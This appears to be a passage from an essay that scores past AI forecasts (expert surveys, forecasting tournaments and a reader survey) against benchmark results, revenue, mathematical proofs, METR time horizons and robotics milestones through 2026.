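The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and has since scored the 38 questions that had resolved by 2025. Participants underestimated how fast AI would progress. The median expert expected AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI reached that level in July 2025.

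Neither group was clearly more accurate across all the questions, which also covered subjects such as climate and nuclear weapons. Participants who feared human extinction most did about as well as those who feared it least, so comparing their accuracy could not settle the argument about distant risks.

Metaculus has a longer record, and Open Philanthropy cites an analysis of 152 of its resolved questions about AI. The community did significantly better than chance on these questions but worse than it did on the site's questions in general. This may be because AI is harder to forecast than other subjects, or because people write harder questions about it.

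Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to forecast where AI would stand at the end of that year, and 421 people took part. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped compare the forecasts for 2025 with what happened.

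| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualised | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
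| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for the first two benchmarks were almost exact, though the RE-Bench result covers only five of its seven tasks. On Cybench, the forecasters expected 27 points of progress, but the actual figure was 47. Some thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because those scores would attract regulators' attention.

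The revenue forecasts missed by much more. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents a starting figure that relied on OpenAI's revenue from the previous August. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure respondents saw, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. The outdated figure accounts for roughly 40 percent of the shortfall. The rest arose because respondents didn't expect sales to grow almost fivefold in a year, even though they were more excited about AI than nearly anyone else.

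The same forecasters expected the public to become much more worried about technology than it did. They were better at extrapolating benchmark scores than at predicting how customers and voters would react. Epoch AI suggests this was partly because they had far better data on benchmarks.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI did so in all three categories that remained after it revised its rules. The median forecasts had put the chance of this at 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the models' ability to act independently, and 30 percent for biological and similar weapons. Those forecasts earn a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by forecasting 50 percent on every question. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters, and they were about a company's decisions as much as about its models.

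As in the tournament, a person's timeline made little difference to accuracy. Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. This fits Epoch AI's point about Ege Erdil and Eli Lifland that two people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they have different views of how closely the tests relate to real work.

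### A bestseller first, then theorems

The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel long before it could do top-level mathematics research. AI Impacts gives their combined forecast for a New York Times bestseller as about 2030. In the preprint of the survey, Grace and colleagues give 22 years, or 2045, for proving theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals, and 27 years, or 2050, for solving a long-unsolved problem.

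Zhang and colleagues report that the forecast date for an AI-written novel had already moved from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in their own 2019 survey. They think progress in language models may explain the change. Researchers had seen much less sign of AI learning to do original mathematics than of it learning to write.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution, which is the 88-hour result that impressed Patel. The computer-checked proof shows that a smooth outside force can drive the fluid's speed to infinity. A solution to the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem and Armstrong and Sotala's example of something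 unpredictable, followed two months later.

Whether these proofs meet the forecasts depends on how much help people gave. The survey question describes an AI that receives a list of famous unsolved problems and solves one "without more input from humans". It is doubtful that the Riemann proof meets that standard, because a mathematician worked on it with Claude. The Navier–Stokes proof is a better candidate, but the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and a colleague, which would mean that people had supplied an important idea. OpenAI denies having seen the work.

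| Milestone in the 2023 survey | Even chance by | Words that matter | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestselling novel or story | about 2030 | "good enough" for the list | hard to judge without publishing one |
| Theorems for top journals | 2045 | "routinely and autonomously", "including generating the theorems" | first condition largely met, second not shown |
| Long-unsolved problem | 2050 | "without more input from humans" | met by Navier–Stokes, unless Buckmaster is right |

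The question about theorems requires the AI to think of publishable theorems as well as prove them "routinely and autonomously". In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz reports that people had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The work was routine and largely autonomous, but people had chosen the problems. Toby Ord's complaint that AI rarely asks deep questions of its own applies to the requirement that the AI think of the theorems.

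Even on a strict reading, the forecasts were far off. The researchers expected it to be 27 years before an AI solved a famous problem, but it took just under three. If Buckmaster is right, the AI still did within three years most of what they had expected to take decades. They also got the order wrong. They expected the novel 15 years before the theorems and 20 years before the famous problem, but the famous problem was solved before the novel was due.

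A likely reason is that respondents judged the tasks by how hard people find them. Very few people can do research mathematics, and nobody had solved these problems. For an AI, it matters more that proofs are easy to check, so thousands of agents can try different approaches and discard the failures without human review. No program can check in the same way whether a chapter of a novel is good.

The mistake is also relevant to the HLMI forecast. The 2023 respondents put publishable theorems two years before HLMI and the unsolved problem three years after it. HLMI could arrive before the problem is solved, since a machine could be better than every mathematician and still fail to solve a problem that no mathematician has solved. Together, the dates show that researchers expected mathematics to be one of the last human abilities AI would match. If they put HLMI late partly because of mathematics,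 that reason no longer holds.

In 2025, the LEAP panel answered an easier version of the question, which also counted AI that substantially helped people solve a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave this a 60 percent chance by 2040. Both proofs clearly qualify. A 60 percent forecast of something that happens has a squared error of only 0.16, which looks respectable. The score is the same whether the proof arrives in 2026 or 2039, so scoring against a single distant deadline can miss a timing error of more than a decade.

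### The length of a task

LEAP's panelists have also forecast METR's time horizon, the measure that the *AI 2027* team used in its timelines model. To calculate it, METR fits a curve to an AI model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In simplified form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. For a success rate of 80 percent, (t/h)^b must equal 1/4. If b is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, so a model with a horizon of three hours at 80 percent would have one of twelve hours at 50 percent. Two headlines about the same model can therefore differ this much if they use different success rates.

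When Wave 8 of LEAP opened on April 20, 2026, the longest AI time horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what the longest would be by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

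That one result exceeded the public's forecast and covered about 84 percent of the increase that experts had expected by December. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours would be right only if the horizon grew by no more than another tenth in nearly eight months. It would reach about 12 hours by the end of the year at the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo estimated in April, or about 8 hours at the older estimate of five and a half months. METR found in October that progress at Anthropic had sped up, so the experts' forecast was almost certainly too low.

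Their longer forecast looks worse. The median expert gave an even chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. The experts' shorter forecast, a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months, implies doubling about every seven months, whereas going from 3.4 to eight hours by the end of 2030 implies doubling only about every three years. These are medians of separate questions, so perhaps no individual expert believed both. But as a group, the experts expected the trend to slow abruptly just after the period for which they had the best data, and the Mythos result showed no sign of a slowdown.

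### Laundry and trucks

The errors have gone in both directions. The 2016 respondents gave AI an even chance of folding laundry as well and as fast as a clothes shop employee by about 2022. In the 2022 survey, the median answer to the same question was 2027. In November 2026, Erdil was still predicting a robot that could fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027. Lack of interest could explain the Angry Birds result but not this one, because a robot that did housework would have a very large market.

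The forecast for the full automation of truck driving also moved later, from 2027 in the 2016 survey to about 2035 in the 2023 survey, so the expected wait grew by about a year. Grace and colleagues found that researchers also expected the work of surgeons and retail salespeople to be automated later than they had in 2016. Of the four occupations in the survey, only AI research had moved earlier.

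Most of the late milestones involve handling objects or moving through the world, while nearly all the early ones involve text, code or proofs. An AI that fails at a proof loses almost nothing and can try again a moment later. A robot that fails to fold a shirt has to pick it up before trying again, and a driverless truck that makes a mistake may kill someone. Researchers did not foresee this split well in 2016. They expected AI to fold laundry about 45 years before it proved publishable theorems.

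HLMI requires machines to do every task, so late milestones matter more than early ones in forecasting when it will arrive. Solving Navier–Stokes 24 years earlier than forecast does not bring HLMI closer if the last task is wiring a house, which the 2023 respondents expected in 2040. The early success in mathematics would matter if the same systems could speed up robotics research, but none of the forecasts scored so far tested that.
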